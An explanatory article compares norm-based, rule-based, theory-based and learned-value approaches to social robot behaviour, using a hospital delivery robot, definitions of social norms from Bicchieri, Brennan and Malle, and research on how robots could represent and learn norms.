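# Norm-based machine ethics compared with rule-based and value-based approaches to robot behaviour

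## Four ways to guide what a robot does among people

Machine ethics is the study of how machines should behave toward people and how to build that behaviour into them. It draws on moral philosophy and computer science. Allen, Wallach and Smit explained in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) that it deals with what machines themselves do, unlike the older field of computer ethics, which deals with what people do with their computers.

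Much of the field concerns social robots, meaning robots that work among people. An industrial robot in a factory usually meets only trained workers, while a social robot meets whoever is there, including people who weren't expecting a robot. Such robots are no longer rare. The International Federation of Robotics, in *service robots see global growth boom*, counted 102,900 sales of professional robots for transport and logistics in 2024, more than half of all professional service robots sold that year.

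A robot can be safe without any ethics in its program. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 systems, uses a distinction from the philosopher James Moor. An implicit ethical agent, such as an aircraft's autopilot, is safe because its engineers designed it that way. An explicit ethical agent draws on ethical knowledge when it decides what to do. A delivery robot that brakes for obstacles is an implicit ethical agent, but braking is not enough when people talk to the robot or need it to move out of their way.

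### A robot, a visitor and a trolley

Suppose a delivery robot is taking medicines to a ward along a busy hospital corridor when a lost visitor asks it for directions. Just then, a porter comes round the corner pushing a patient on a trolley, which cannot get past if the robot stands in the middle of the corridor. The robot can drive on without answering, stop where it is and answer, or pull in to the wall, let the trolley pass and then answer.

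Most people would move to the wall and hardly notice they had made a decision. A robot's designer has to specify where that decision comes from. Allen and colleagues, who noted in 2006 that robot couriers were already in use in hospitals, asked whether a good robot should hurry to help a stranger if this delays its owner's tasks, and whether the owner should control that setting. Robots in use today do not always manage even the easier part of the problem, making room. In *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), researchers who walked alongside delivery robots on city streets found that people consistently had to give way and that a robot rarely moved first to avoid anyone.

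A robot also has to notice what is happening around it. Ross Koppel, a professor of medical informatics, told Proof News for *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* that a nurse walking down a hallway can see a patient struggling or hear someone gasping, and that robots cannot do this work. The corridor example assumes that the robot has recognised the visitor, the question and the trolley. This assumption is generous, but the approaches could not be compared without it.

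### What each strategy has the robot consult

A robot can follow the norms of the community it works in. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, which enough members of a community follow and demand of each other. In the corridor, the norms are probably that everyone makes way for a patient on a trolley and that staff do not ignore a visitor who asks for help. Such norms need not be written down, and they may be very local. *Robots in Organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) found dramatic differences between a hospital's medical and post-partum units in how people integrated an autonomous delivery robot, so the units may well differ in what they expect of a robot too.

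A robot that obeys explicit rules consults a list written by a designer or an authority. Each rule pairs a condition with an action that it requires, forbids or permits, and the robot must follow the rule whether or not anyone on the ward behaves that way. For example, a rule might require the robot to move to the nearest wall and stop if a patient trolley is within five metres. Allen and colleagues point to two choices in writing such a list. Rules can be specific ("Obey posted speed limits") or abstract ("Never cause harm to a human being"). They can also be hard constraints, which the robot must never violate, or soft ones, which it may stretch in pursuit of another goal. Such a robot behaves inoffensively as long as the designers foresaw its situation. If nobody thought of lost visitors, the robot can still make way for a trolley but has no rule for answering a visitor who asks for directions.

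A robot that applies a codified ethical theory works out what to do in this corridor from a general account of right action. Tolmeijer and colleagues illustrate the main theories with a woman who helps an elderly man when teenagers harass him on the subway. A consequentialist judges her action good because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement, so people are better off overall. A deontologist approves because she kept a duty to help people in distress, and a virtue ethicist because she showed benevolence and courage. In the hospital, a consequentialist robot would have to estimate and add up the patient's discomfort, the visitor's worry and the harm from late medicines. A duty-based robot would check its options against duties such as helping those in need and keeping commitments. Both robots might well end up at the wall, but for different reasons.

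A robot that acts on learned values uses a reward function, or a set of preferences, that it has inferred from people's behaviour, choices or feedback. Engineers might record a few hundred trips by human porters, or show people pairs of video clips and ask which robot behaved better. The robot then looks for the preferences that best explain the trips or answers, so nobody has to tell it that trolleys have priority. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, see a recent trend toward designing moral machines with reinforcement learning, the technique behind much of this work, and complain that the trend has sidelined the philosophical literature.

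### Reinforcement learning and the reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called the agent, by trial and error. In each state (where it is, who is near, what it carries), the agent picks an action. The action leads to a new state, possibly with an element of chance, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The reward function calculates this number from the original state, the action and the new state. A policy assigns an action to each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over time.

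In a simplified version of the corridor example, with invented numbers, the designer gives 20 points for delivering the medicines and 5 for answering the visitor, and takes away 1 point for every ten seconds of the trip and 30 if the porter has to stop.

| What the robot does | Trip time | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 60 seconds | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| Stops in the middle and answers | 80 seconds | 20 − 8 − 30 + 5 = −13 |
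| Pulls in, waits, then answers | 100 seconds | 20 − 10 + 5 = 15 |

The robot learns without this table, by trying actions, collecting points and shifting toward whatever led to higher totals. Pulling in to the wall earns no points immediately and takes time, but it is part of the best policy because of the points that come later. It beats driving past by only one point. If the designer had given 3 points for an answer instead of 5, pulling in would total 13, and the trained robot would drive straight past the visitor.

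In this version the designer wrote the reward function by hand, so the robot has learned how to behave but has not learned any values. To learn values, it would have to get the reward function from people. One way to do this is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine observes behaviour, such as that of the porters, and infers the reward function that would explain it. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed research that tries to make reinforcement learning agents behave ethically, and found that researchers changed the reward function more often than any other part.

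### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

Much of the literature sorts systems differently, using a scheme from *Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005). In top-down design, engineers translate ethical knowledge that people already have into a program. Tolmeijer and colleagues say this approach makes behaviour predictable, but warn that the translation can lose or distort what people meant. In bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples, somewhat as a child learns what is acceptable without hearing a theory. It may learn the wrong lesson, or fail on cases unlike its examples. Hybrid design combines the two.

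In *Computational Machine Ethics*, a more recent survey, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) keep the scheme but admit that sorting systems into it is somewhat subjective. Explicit rules and codified theories are mostly top-down, and learned values are bottom-up. Norms can be either or a mix of both, because a designer can program the ward's norms into the robot, the robot can learn them by watching and asking, or it can start from the designer's list and correct it.

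The older scheme classifies systems by how they acquire their guidance, while the four strategies differ in what the guidance is. Suppose two robots watch the same porters stand aside for the same trolleys. One stores an instruction, "make way for trolleys here", with an estimate of how many people follow it and how strongly they insist on it. The other stores a number that penalises blocking a trolley. Both learned bottom-up, and both will ordinarily pull in to the wall, but only the first has learned a norm.

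Zhong and colleagues also do not strictly separate ethical principles, social norms and legal rules, since the three overlap and researchers use the terms loosely. This is reasonable in a survey, but the distinction matters for a robot on a ward once staff stop following the rule book, because a norm-following robot and a rule-obeying robot will then behave differently.

### Verdicts, degrees of good, and reasons

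An instruction and a number are different kinds of guidance, and Knoks and Slavkovik offer a vocabulary for the difference. They take it from metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what concepts such as "ought", "good" and "reason" have in common across morality, law and self-interest. Deontic terms say what is right, wrong, required, forbidden or permitted. Evaluative terms say what is good, bad, better or worse. A third group concerns reasons: a fact can be a reason for an action or against it. (They add a fourth group, for whether a response is fitting. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes has done a good thing and still not got things right.)

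Evaluative terms such as "good" work differently from deontic terms such as "right". Goodness comes in degrees, and some things are neither good nor bad. On the standard account that Knoks and Slavkovik present, each action open to the agent is either right or wrong, and rightness does not come in degrees.

They also distinguish an overall verdict from a consideration that merely contributes to one. In their example, a familiar one in philosophy, you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you could save a drowning child. Overall, you are required to save the child, and going to dinner instead is impermissible. The danger to the child is a reason that largely explains this verdict. The promise is still a reason to go to dinner, though the child's danger outweighs it, and it helps explain why you feel you owe your friend an apology even though you did the right thing.

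The corridor case has the same structure on a smaller scale. Overall, the robot should make way for the trolley first. But the visitor's question still counts while the trolley passes, so it is better for the robot to say "one moment, please" than to say nothing, and it should not simply drive off afterwards. A robot that stores only the verdict has no record that it still owes the visitor an answer.

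People state norms and explicit rules in deontic terms, such as "make way", "do not block the corridor" and "visitors may use this lift". Rewards do not fit those terms. A reward comes in degrees, so Knoks and Slavkovik read it either as an amount of good or bad or as a reason for or against, and never as a prohibition. In the toy example, other rewards and penalties can outweigh the 30-point penalty for stopping the porter. Suppose the designer, worried about late medicines and neglected visitors, raises the penalty for every ten seconds to 16 points and the reward for an answer to 70. Stopping in front of the trolley now totals −68, against −70 for pulling in and −76 for driving on, so the robot blocks the patient because that is the least bad option. A designer who wants the robot never to do this has to add something that the other numbers cannot outweigh, such as a hard constraint on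 what the robot may do.

Norms fit this contrast a little less neatly because they also have degrees. Malle and colleagues hold that communities demand some things more strongly than others, and that English marks the steps, from "frowned upon" up to "forbidden". These degrees, however, describe how strongly people insist on a norm, which matters most when a robot cannot satisfy two norms at once. Each norm then works much like the promise and the drowning child, as a consideration with a certain weight, and the robot still needs an overall judgment about what to do.

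### Two meanings of "value-based"

Knoks and Slavkovik call the notion of value ambiguous and think writers on AI overuse it. For example, the phrase "value-based robot" can describe two quite different machines.

One robot acts on learned values, in the form of a reward function or a set of preferences that it inferred from people. These values need not have names. Some of the learned numbers may correspond to consideration for patients, but neither the robot nor its engineers can necessarily identify which ones.

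The other kind of system has stated values, which it represents openly and uses as reasons, including reasons for or against a norm. Malle and colleagues give fairness, freedom and dignity as examples, and note that such values apply to far more actions and contexts than norms do. Zhong and colleagues describe a 2023 system of this kind by Grandi and others. It expresses an agent's values in a logic that can handle time, ranks them by importance in a list that an engineer can read and dispute, and compares whole plans of action by how they fare against that ranking.

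Some systems fall between the two. Zhong and colleagues also describe a conversational agent that asks people survey questions while they play a game. Its designers wanted it to show respect, so in training they penalised it for asking a question while the player was busy. The designers could have named and defended that value, but the agent has no stated value to cite as a reason. It has not learned its values from people either, since the designers chose the penalty themselves.

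Reinforcement learning uses "value" in another sense. A "value function" estimates how much reward an agent can expect from a given state onward. The reward need not reflect moral values, so even a robot rewarded only for delivering boxes quickly can have a value function.

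## What a norm is, and how it differs from a habit, a rule and a value

A hospital robot that stores the instruction "make way for trolleys here" has learned a norm only if making way is a norm on that ward. The porters might stand aside because everyone expects it of them, because the hospital's rule book requires it, or just to avoid being hit. These look the same to an observer. Malle and colleagues wrote their definition of a norm with robots in mind, drawing on two accounts from philosophy, one by Cristina Bicchieri and one by Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues. All three accounts differ from one another.

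### Three definitions

Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, defines a social norm by what people prefer and what they expect. She starts from a rule of behaviour for situations where people's interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. The rule is a social norm in a population if enough people meet two conditions:

- **Contingency.** The person knows that the rule exists and applies to situations of this type.
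- **Conditional preference.** The person prefers to conform, provided that they believe enough others conform (empirical expectations) and that enough others expect them to conform (normative expectations). Some people need more: they conform only if they believe that the others also want them to and may reward or punish them.

A norm exists if enough people have the conditional preference to conform, and people follow it if enough of them also believe that the conditions hold. So a norm can exist without anyone following it. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, later described normative expectations as second-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about what other people think one ought to do.

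A simple game shows the effect of the conditional preference. Two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Someone who cares only about the payoff defects whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, so two such people end up with 1 each. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation most prefers that both cooperate, then that both defect, then defecting alone, and least prefers cooperating alone. This person's best choice is therefore to do whatever the other does. Two norm followers can settle into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on what they expect of each other, and one who sees the other defect may go back to playing selfishly.

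Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood define norms by judgments instead of preferences in their 2013 book, *Explaining Norms*. According to Henderson's (2014) review, which has the same title, they hold that a normative principle is a norm within a group if and only if a significant proportion of members have normative attitudes that correspond to it, and a significant proportion know that a significant proportion have these attitudes. Normative attitudes include beliefs about what people ought to do, expectations that they do it, and reactions such as resentment. *Norms, Attitudes, and Compliance* (Galoob and Hill, 2015) gives the example of promises. "Ordinarily keep your promises" is a norm only where many people judge that someone who breaks a promise for gain has acted wrongly, and the person let down may fittingly resent it.

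Malle and colleagues' definition has two parts. Prevalence is how widely people in the community follow an instruction, and normative demand is how strongly they require each other to follow it. The instruction is a norm only if enough people do both.

| | Bicchieri | Brennan and colleagues | Malle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enough people must have or do | Prefer to conform if others conform and expect it | Hold normative attitudes that fit the principle | Follow the instruction and demand it of each other |
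| Must people actually follow it? | No | No | Yes |
| What people must know | That the rule exists and applies | That many others share the attitudes | Nothing further |
| Are sanctions necessary? | No | No | No |

Brennan and colleagues reject Bicchieri's account with a series of counterexamples. In one, the imaginary Philanthropians judge that everyone must give half their income to the poor, and they disapprove of anyone who doesn't. But they would all rather buy luxury goods, whatever others do, so they have a norm without the conditional preference that Bicchieri's account requires. Henderson finds these people implausible, since someone who disapproves of stinginess presumably cares a little about what others do with their money. Gaus (2014), in *Explaining Norms*, another review of the book, objects to the method. Such cases test whether a definition fits how English speakers use the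 word "norm", whereas he would judge a definition by how well it explains and predicts behaviour. He thinks experiments support Bicchieri's definition.

Gaus's standard suits robot design because a designer has to find out what a particular ward's norms are, and can try to estimate prevalence and demand. However, it is easy to measure the wrong thing. Malle and colleagues asked people to name the norms for everyday scenes and reported prevalence rates from 94% for the top norm to 21% for the eighth. These figures appear to count the people who named each norm rather than the people who follow it.

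### Norms that people demand but do not follow

The definitions give different answers when people insist on something that hardly anyone does. Brennan and colleagues imagine that nearly all Moldovans believe one must not urinate in public swimming pools and disapprove of anyone who does, yet most do it themselves, guiltily and in secret. In Gaus's version, everyone does it, and each mistakenly thinks that the others don't. Brennan and colleagues conclude that the Moldovans have a norm, but on Malle's definition they don't, because nobody follows the instruction.

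On Bicchieri's account, whether the Moldovans have a social norm depends on what they prefer. They already believe that others conform and expect them to conform. If they would still rather not, they lack the conditional preference that a social norm requires. They do have a norm if they would prefer to conform, even if they keep giving in to temptation.

Bicchieri takes an example from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers with norms of sharing and returning favours. In her retelling, they mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and leave them owing a favour, and they hunted alone to avoid having to share. They neither broke the norms nor visibly followed them, but their behaviour makes no sense without them.

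Malle and colleagues partly allow for this, noting that strong demand sometimes persists while prevalence declines, and that prevalence can be high with only modest demand if people benefit from conforming. Suppose staff on a ward still insist that nobody leaves equipment in the corridor, although most of them now do. If too few people keep the corridor clear, this is no longer a norm under Malle's definition. But a robot that parks there because it has seen wheelchairs left in the corridor will still annoy people. It would do better to estimate prevalence and demand separately than to judge only whether the norm exists.

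### Norms without sanctions

None of the three definitions requires punishment, but others do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the political scientist Robert Axelrod says a norm exists where people regularly act in a certain way and others punish them when they don't, and the sociologist James Coleman equates a norm with a set of sanctions. One difficulty with these definitions is that people often follow norms even when nobody could catch them breaking one. Another is that punishing someone takes effort, which everyone would rather leave to someone else.

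Malle and colleagues hold that a norm would still be a norm if a community never needed sanctions to maintain it. Bicchieri explains how people could follow a norm without sanctions. Some conform because they fear punishment and some because they want to please, but others accept that what people expect of them is reasonable, and they conform even when unobserved. Her account also leaves more room for robots than one based on sanctions, because scolding a robot has no effect unless an engineer has given it a way to register the scolding.

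### Habits, preferences and conventions

Many people put milk in their coffee, but they don't demand it of each other, so Malle and colleagues call it a widespread preference. Lining up to order coffee is a norm because people expect it of each other.

Shared expectations alone do not make a behaviour a norm. Bicchieri points out that people in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect one another to keep doing so. They would be puzzled to see someone out in shirtsleeves, but their expectations do not affect anyone's decision to wear a coat. Her test is whether people would keep doing something if they stopped expecting others to do it. They would still wear coats, and she would still brush her teeth, but a person who saw everyone else push to the front would probably stop queueing.

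Brennan and colleagues describe a case in which people depend on one another but have no norm. As Henderson retells it, a group of friends meets for lunch at noon at Imelda's Inn. Another time or place would have done as well, so each goes because the others go. But they loathe rules, and none would criticise a friend who stayed away.

Conventions are harder to separate from norms. In a convention, such as putting the fork to the left of the plate, people mainly want to do what others do, so Bicchieri sees no conflict of interest for a social norm to resolve. Southwood and Eriksson (2011) also argue, in *Norms and Conventions*, that treating the two as the same kind of thing is a serious mistake. On Malle's definition, however, keeping to one side of a hospital corridor is a norm as soon as enough people do it and tell off those who don't. This broader definition is probably more useful for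 a robot that has to get down the corridor.

### Laws and written rules

Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for informal norms and treats legal rules separately, because formal sanctions back them. Brennan and colleagues instead count laws as formal norms. As Galoob and Hill explain, a formal norm has an identifiable source, which usually also has the authority to interpret and enforce it. The members of a group interpret and enforce an informal norm themselves, and nobody can look up the correct reading.

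A written rule can conflict with a community's norm. Bicchieri imagines a country where the law forbids bribing officials and many people personally condemn it, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. A written rule can also be a norm, as when a hospital forbids phone calls in the corridor and staff both follow the rule and insist on it. A robot can't tell from the rule book alone which rules are also norms.

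### Moral principles

Bicchieri separates social norms from moral ones by the same test that she applies to coats. She has good reasons not to kill people she dislikes, and these reasons would remain even if everyone around her took to killing. Commitment to a moral norm is, at least in principle, unconditional. (She concedes in a footnote that it can fail in practice, and cites the testimony of concentration camp survivors and the recollections of SS officers.)

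Brennan and colleagues instead distinguish social norms from moral norms by how people would justify the judgment. Gaus reports that their standard example of a social norm is the Oxford dons' custom of passing the port to the left, which the dons would defend at least partly by saying that it is the done thing at Oxford. In their view, a moral norm cannot rest even partly on what people do. A review in Jotwell, discussing Southwood's version of the view, explains that a social practice may still help determine when a moral principle applies.

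Social and moral norms are hard to separate in this way. Testini (2025) gives the example of a visitor who enters a Hindu temple without removing their shoes. The norm is plainly social, but the visitor may appropriately feel guilty and bystanders may blame them. Perhaps the custom only determines what counts as disrespect, and the underlying principle is moral. But Henderson worries that this reasoning could turn most social norms into moral ones, since people so often follow them out of fairness, loyalty or concern for others. *Moral Accountability and Social Norms*, an essay in the journal *Social Philosophy and Policy*, accepts the overlap and treats a significant part of a society's social norms as moral norms too.

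A robot's designer must decide which norms the robot may drop when people stop following them. If staff no longer make way at a certain door, the robot can reasonably stop doing so too. If staff start reading patients' private letters, the robot should not join in.

A moral demand that almost nobody accepts is not a community norm under any of the three definitions. Gaus gives the example of someone who condemns slavery in a society where everyone else accepts it. He calls this person's demand a personal norm, and criticizes Brennan and colleagues for leaving such norms out when they set out to define norms in general. Malle's definition also excludes them, because they are neither prevalent nor backed by the community. A robot could still act on such a demand, but only as an explicit rule or a value. This matters a great deal if a community's prevailing norms are bad, a problem discussed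 in a later section.

### Values

Norms are much more specific than values. When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they mentioned applied to only one of the contexts. Dignity, by contrast, bears on how a robot speaks to a patient, whether it enters the room while the patient is dressing, and what it says about the patient in the corridor afterwards. But the value alone does not specify that the robot should knock. Staff on two wards can value dignity equally and still have different norms about knocking. A robot that has learned only a norm of knocking on doors has no guidance for approaching a patient behind a curtain.

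### Whether a robot can comply or only conform

Behaviour conforms to a norm if it matches what the norm requires. For compliance, as Malle and colleagues define it, the agent must also know that enough people follow the norm and demand it, and must try to follow it for those reasons.

Malle and Brennan and colleagues use "compliance" and "conforming" differently. According to Galoob and Hill, compliance for Brennan and colleagues includes both "following" a norm, where the norm itself is the person's justification, and "conforming", where the person does what the norm requires for other reasons connected with it. A porter who makes way only to avoid disapproval conforms in this sense but arguably complies in Malle's, because the community's demand is part of the porter's reason.

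A robot with a hard-coded line such as "if a trolley approaches, move to the wall" can conform to a norm but cannot act because of it. Its programmer may well have written the line because staff make way for trolleys and insist on it. In that case the programmer acted because of the norm, but the robot has no information about what staff do or demand. If staff began to insist that robots keep moving, this one would still move to the wall.

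Learning does not necessarily give a robot norms. Malle and colleagues object that most learning methods produce behaviour that fits human patterns or sanctions without representing any norm. The pattern might reflect a desire or a habit, or it might have nothing to do with expectations, as when people walk upright because it suits their anatomy.

Suppose instead that a robot keeps estimates of prevalence and demand, and would stop making way if both fell far enough. Its behaviour now depends on the right facts. Whether it "knows" these facts and "tries" to act on them depends on what those words mean. If they require consciousness, this design doesn't provide it. But Bicchieri notes that people often follow norms automatically, and she therefore treats a belief or preference as a disposition to act in certain ways in the relevant circumstances. She is writing about people, but the robot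 has dispositions of this kind.

Brennan and colleagues set a stricter condition for following a norm, which is a desire to act on it for its own sake. Galoob and Hill find this notion mysterious. They think it more plausible that someone has internalised a norm if they treat it as a reason when they deliberate and plan. A robot could come closer to doing that than to having the desire Brennan and colleagues describe.

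One reply is that users may need only conformity from a robot. The patient on the trolley gets past whether the robot is following a norm or merely conforming to it. Brennan and colleagues themselves argue that people can satisfy nearly every social norm by conforming, and that people usually obey laws this way. Galoob and Hill disagree about certain norms, such as those of public office, which they say a person breaches by doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. They add that some writers hold the same view about making amends. These exceptions hardly affect a robot that carries medicines, though they might affect one that apologises.

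Conformity therefore seems to be enough while the ward stays as the designer expected, but it stops being enough when the norms change or conflict, or when someone asks the robot why it did something. Malle and colleagues point out that an agent without representations of norms cannot recognise that two of them conflict, let alone explain how to resolve the conflict. For these purposes the robot needs usable information about the norms and the community, and it is hard to see what a user would gain from also being assured that the robot "really" complies.

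### Whether norms made for people bind robots

One position is that norms bind only those who can answer for what they do, so a robot could conform to every norm on the ward without owing anyone anything. Brennan and colleagues hold that the core function of norms is to make people accountable to one another, so that others have a recognised right to determine how one behaves. *Moral Accountability and Social Norms* similarly holds that resentment is fitting only when people can reasonably expect one another to recognise the demands in question. Bicchieri writes that it is irrational to resent a malfunctioning computer but reasonable to resent a seller who should have known about the defect and disclosed it. By the same reasoning, if the robot blocks a porter's way, the porter has a complaint against the hospital or the manufacturer. The norms bind those organisations, which meet their obligations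 by deploying a robot that conforms.

This position weakens if norms do not depend on accountability, because a norm might then apply to a machine that cannot answer for itself. Both reviewers have doubts about whether norms do depend on it. Gaus could not find the part of the Brennan definition that makes accountability follow. He says he disapproves of eating sushi but does not hold people who like it accountable. Henderson compares the claim about the function of norms to saying that the function of automobiles is automotive transportation.

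Malle and colleagues argue that no human community can exist without norms, so a community that includes machines as partners presumably can't either, and robots that join it must follow its norms. This is a good reason to build robots that follow norms, but it does not show that the robots have obligations. By Malle's definition, members of a community demand things of each other, so a delivery robot that demands nothing of anyone is at most a partial member.

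People can still make demands of the robot, but these may differ from the demands they make of each other. For Bicchieri, a norm belongs to a particular population and type of situation, and Malle and colleagues count the agent's own role as part of the context. Staff might expect a porter to stop and comfort a frightened patient, but expect the robot to fetch someone. A designer who copies the porters' norms into the robot is guessing that people will expect the robot to follow them too.

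## How a robot can represent, learn and weigh norms

To do more than conform, a robot needs norms in a form that it can look up, compare and revise. Malle and colleagues sketched such a design in 2019. In the hospital corridor it would work roughly like this:

1. The robot recognises its context: a corridor, a visitor asking a question, a trolley on its way.
2. It activates the norms for that context and ignores the rest.
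3. Each prescription, such as "answer when addressed", becomes a goal, and the strength of people's demand sets its priority. Each prohibition stops any plan that would violate it. Permissions leave the current goal as it is.
4. If the robot cannot satisfy every active norm, it looks for the action whose violations cost least.
5. It then adjusts its norms in response to what people do and say.

Researchers have worked on most of these steps, though largely one at a time and in simulation.

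### Norms with a strength

Malle and colleagues see a problem with the obvious way to write a norm, as a conditional of the form "if the context is C, then action A is required". In classical logic a conditional is true whenever its first part is false, so a robot in the car park would have to accept "if I am on the ward, I must sing" as a true norm.

Some researchers prefer an operator, D(A, C), that relates an action A directly to a context C and has a value between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed, and values in between express degrees. As an invented example, the values in a hospital ward might be 0.95 for keeping the passage clear, 0.75 for answering people who speak to the robot, 0.5 for using the visitors' lift and 0.1 for entering a room while the patient is dressing.

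Four studies in Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* provide decent evidence that people grade norms like this. English speakers ranked or rated terms by how strong a norm they express. In the last study, 190 people both ranked and rated the terms, and five levels of prescription and five of prohibition stayed distinct under both methods. On a scale from 1 to 11, "suggested" averaged 5.4, "expected" 8.9 and "required" 10.3, while "frowned upon" averaged 4.3 and "forbidden" 10.6. Malle leaves open whether the steps between these terms are equal or whether people agree only on the order. This matters mainly for a robot that has to add up the strengths of several norms rather than follow just one.

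The 2019 design also records prevalence, as the uncertainty around the value. If almost everyone keeps the passage clear, the robot stores a narrow interval around 0.95, and if many people don't, it stores a wide one. This is compact, but a wide interval could mean either that half the staff ignore the norm or that the robot has asked only three people. The robot should ask more people in the second case, but in the first it already has enough answers, and more will not narrow the interval.

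It seems better to store a norm's deontic force and its prevalence separately. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) describe a norm by its community, context, action, deontic force and prevalence, with force running from −1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest prescription. Olson and Forbus likewise give each norm one slot for its evaluation (obligatory, permissible or impermissible) and another for its prevalence. With separate entries, a robot can represent a ward where staff insist that the corridor be kept clear but still leave wheelchairs in it.

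### From a scene to goals and stops

For Malle and colleagues, context includes the place, the time of day, the type of event, who is present in what role, and the robot's own role. Machines in 2019 could classify objects but not reliably recognise such relations, though recent models are much better at it.

Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, explored two models of how the features a robot detects could activate norms. In the first, the robot collects features until a particular context is likely, then loads all the norms for that context. In the second, each feature activates its own norms, and the robot never decides what context it is in. For example, a patient on a trolley activates "make way" whether the robot is in a corridor or a lift. A robot using the first model that mistakes a waiting area for a corridor would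 load the whole set of norms for the wrong context. A robot using the second might make way for an empty trolley parked for repair.

Both models depend on norms being specific to contexts. The 2019 paper's early data suggested that they are, and a fuller study supports this for prescriptions but much less for prohibitions. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021), 119 people looked at pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library, a beach and a restaurant. They had a minute per picture to type what one is supposed, allowed or not allowed to do there. Among the ten most common answers for each of eight scenes, 87.5% of prescriptions appeared for only one scene, compared with 48.8% of prohibitions. People also listed fewer prohibitions and agreed on them less.

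A second experiment tested recognition instead of recall. About 320 people saw a scene and a series of actions, and said whether each action was prescribed, permitted or prohibited there. Half of the actions came from the common answers for that scene and half from other scenes.

| | Said yes: norm from this scene | Said yes: norm from another scene | Time to say yes: this scene | Time to say yes: another scene |
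|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 95% | 51% | 1.09 s | 1.33 s |
| Prohibitions | 83% | 68% | 1.52 s | 1.37 s |

The 95% figure suggests that counting how many people name a norm understates how many accept it, since people who don't think of a norm within a minute usually still recognise it. People accepted prescriptions borrowed from another scene 51% of the time, so norms are less tied to their contexts than the lists suggest. The eight scenes were also very different from one another, and eight kinds of restaurant would presumably share more norms.

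The researchers think prohibitions come to mind slowly because a scene immediately evokes prescriptions, whereas people retrieve a prohibition only when they consider the action. For example, no beach allows murder, but people don't need to be reminded of this when they arrive at one. They may wonder about nudity, because some beaches allow it.

Checking every possible action against every prohibition would quickly become unmanageable, so the 2019 paper proposes that the robot plan mainly from the prescriptions for its context. The robot may pursue a goal that matches one of them, and it can ask about any other goal with a remark such as "This goal is not among my duties…". The paper calls prescriptions safe to pursue if the right ones are active, which seems too optimistic. "Answer when addressed" is a good prescription, but a robot that follows it could tell a stranger which patient is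 in which bed. The robot still has to check each answer against the prohibitions.

How people organise the norms for a scene remains unclear. Malle and colleagues suspect that the norms form a network, with a core of strong or widely shared norms, a periphery of weaker ones, and links between norms that tend to become active together. The evidence so far is limited. People tend to list the more widely shared norms first, but the correlation is weak (−0.26). A network of norms would also have to differ from the network of word meanings. For example, "table" and "chair" are close in meaning, but people are supposed to eat at a table and sit on a chair.

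### What a robot can learn by watching

Malle and colleagues sort the evidence for a norm into four kinds: instructions, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and other people's approval or disapproval. They use an ice-cream stand to show why patterns alone are not enough. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queue is evidence of a norm. One clue is that people queue in much the same way but eat in many different ways. Another is that people queue even though they would rather order at once, and their queueing benefits the others in line. The clearest clue comes when someone pushes in and gets told off.

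All four kinds of evidence have gaps. People rarely state their norms, and when they do, they leave out much of the context. Prohibitions are hard to observe because someone who obeys one usually does nothing visible. A robot could watch a ward for a month, never see anyone read a patient's letters, and still not know whether reading them is forbidden or nobody was interested. People are rarely praised for following ordinary norms, such as standing in line. Disapproval is informative, but it is rarest in communities that keep their norms, where a designer would most like to train a robot. To learn from consequences, the robot must work out what a person wanted and what they gave up, which no algorithm could do in 2019.

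Norms also depend on roles, so a robot that learns the norms of a classroom from the pupils will wrongly conclude that the teacher keeps breaking them. A robot could in principle try things out and see who objects, but Malle and colleagues do not want robots experimenting on people. (A later section compares norm learning with inverse reinforcement learning.) Olson and Forbus add stories as a source of norms, for example one in which Nia's mother was upset with her for doing something. A robot can learn a prohibition from a story without seeing anyone violate it.

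*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that learns norms from several sources and tracks the quality of the evidence. It uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates support for a claim from lack of evidence against it. Each norm gets two numbers. The lower one measures how far the evidence supports the norm, and the upper one measures how far the evidence leaves it possible. In the paper's example, "yelling is forbidden in the library" has the interval 0.9 to 1, while "talking is forbidden" has 0.3 to 0.6 because the evidence is weaker and mixed. These intervals describe the robot's confidence that a norm holds, not how strongly people insist on it.

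The algorithm received 30 people's answers about which actions are allowed in a library and on a jogging path. Four of the six actions were the same in both places: running, sitting, walking and washing hands. The intervals started wide, narrowed with each person's answers, and converged on the share of people who had said yes in each place, so the algorithm learned that running is fine on the path but not in the library. The task was easy because people answered a direct question, the context was already labelled, and the data covered only permissions. Data from watching strangers in a real library would be much messier.

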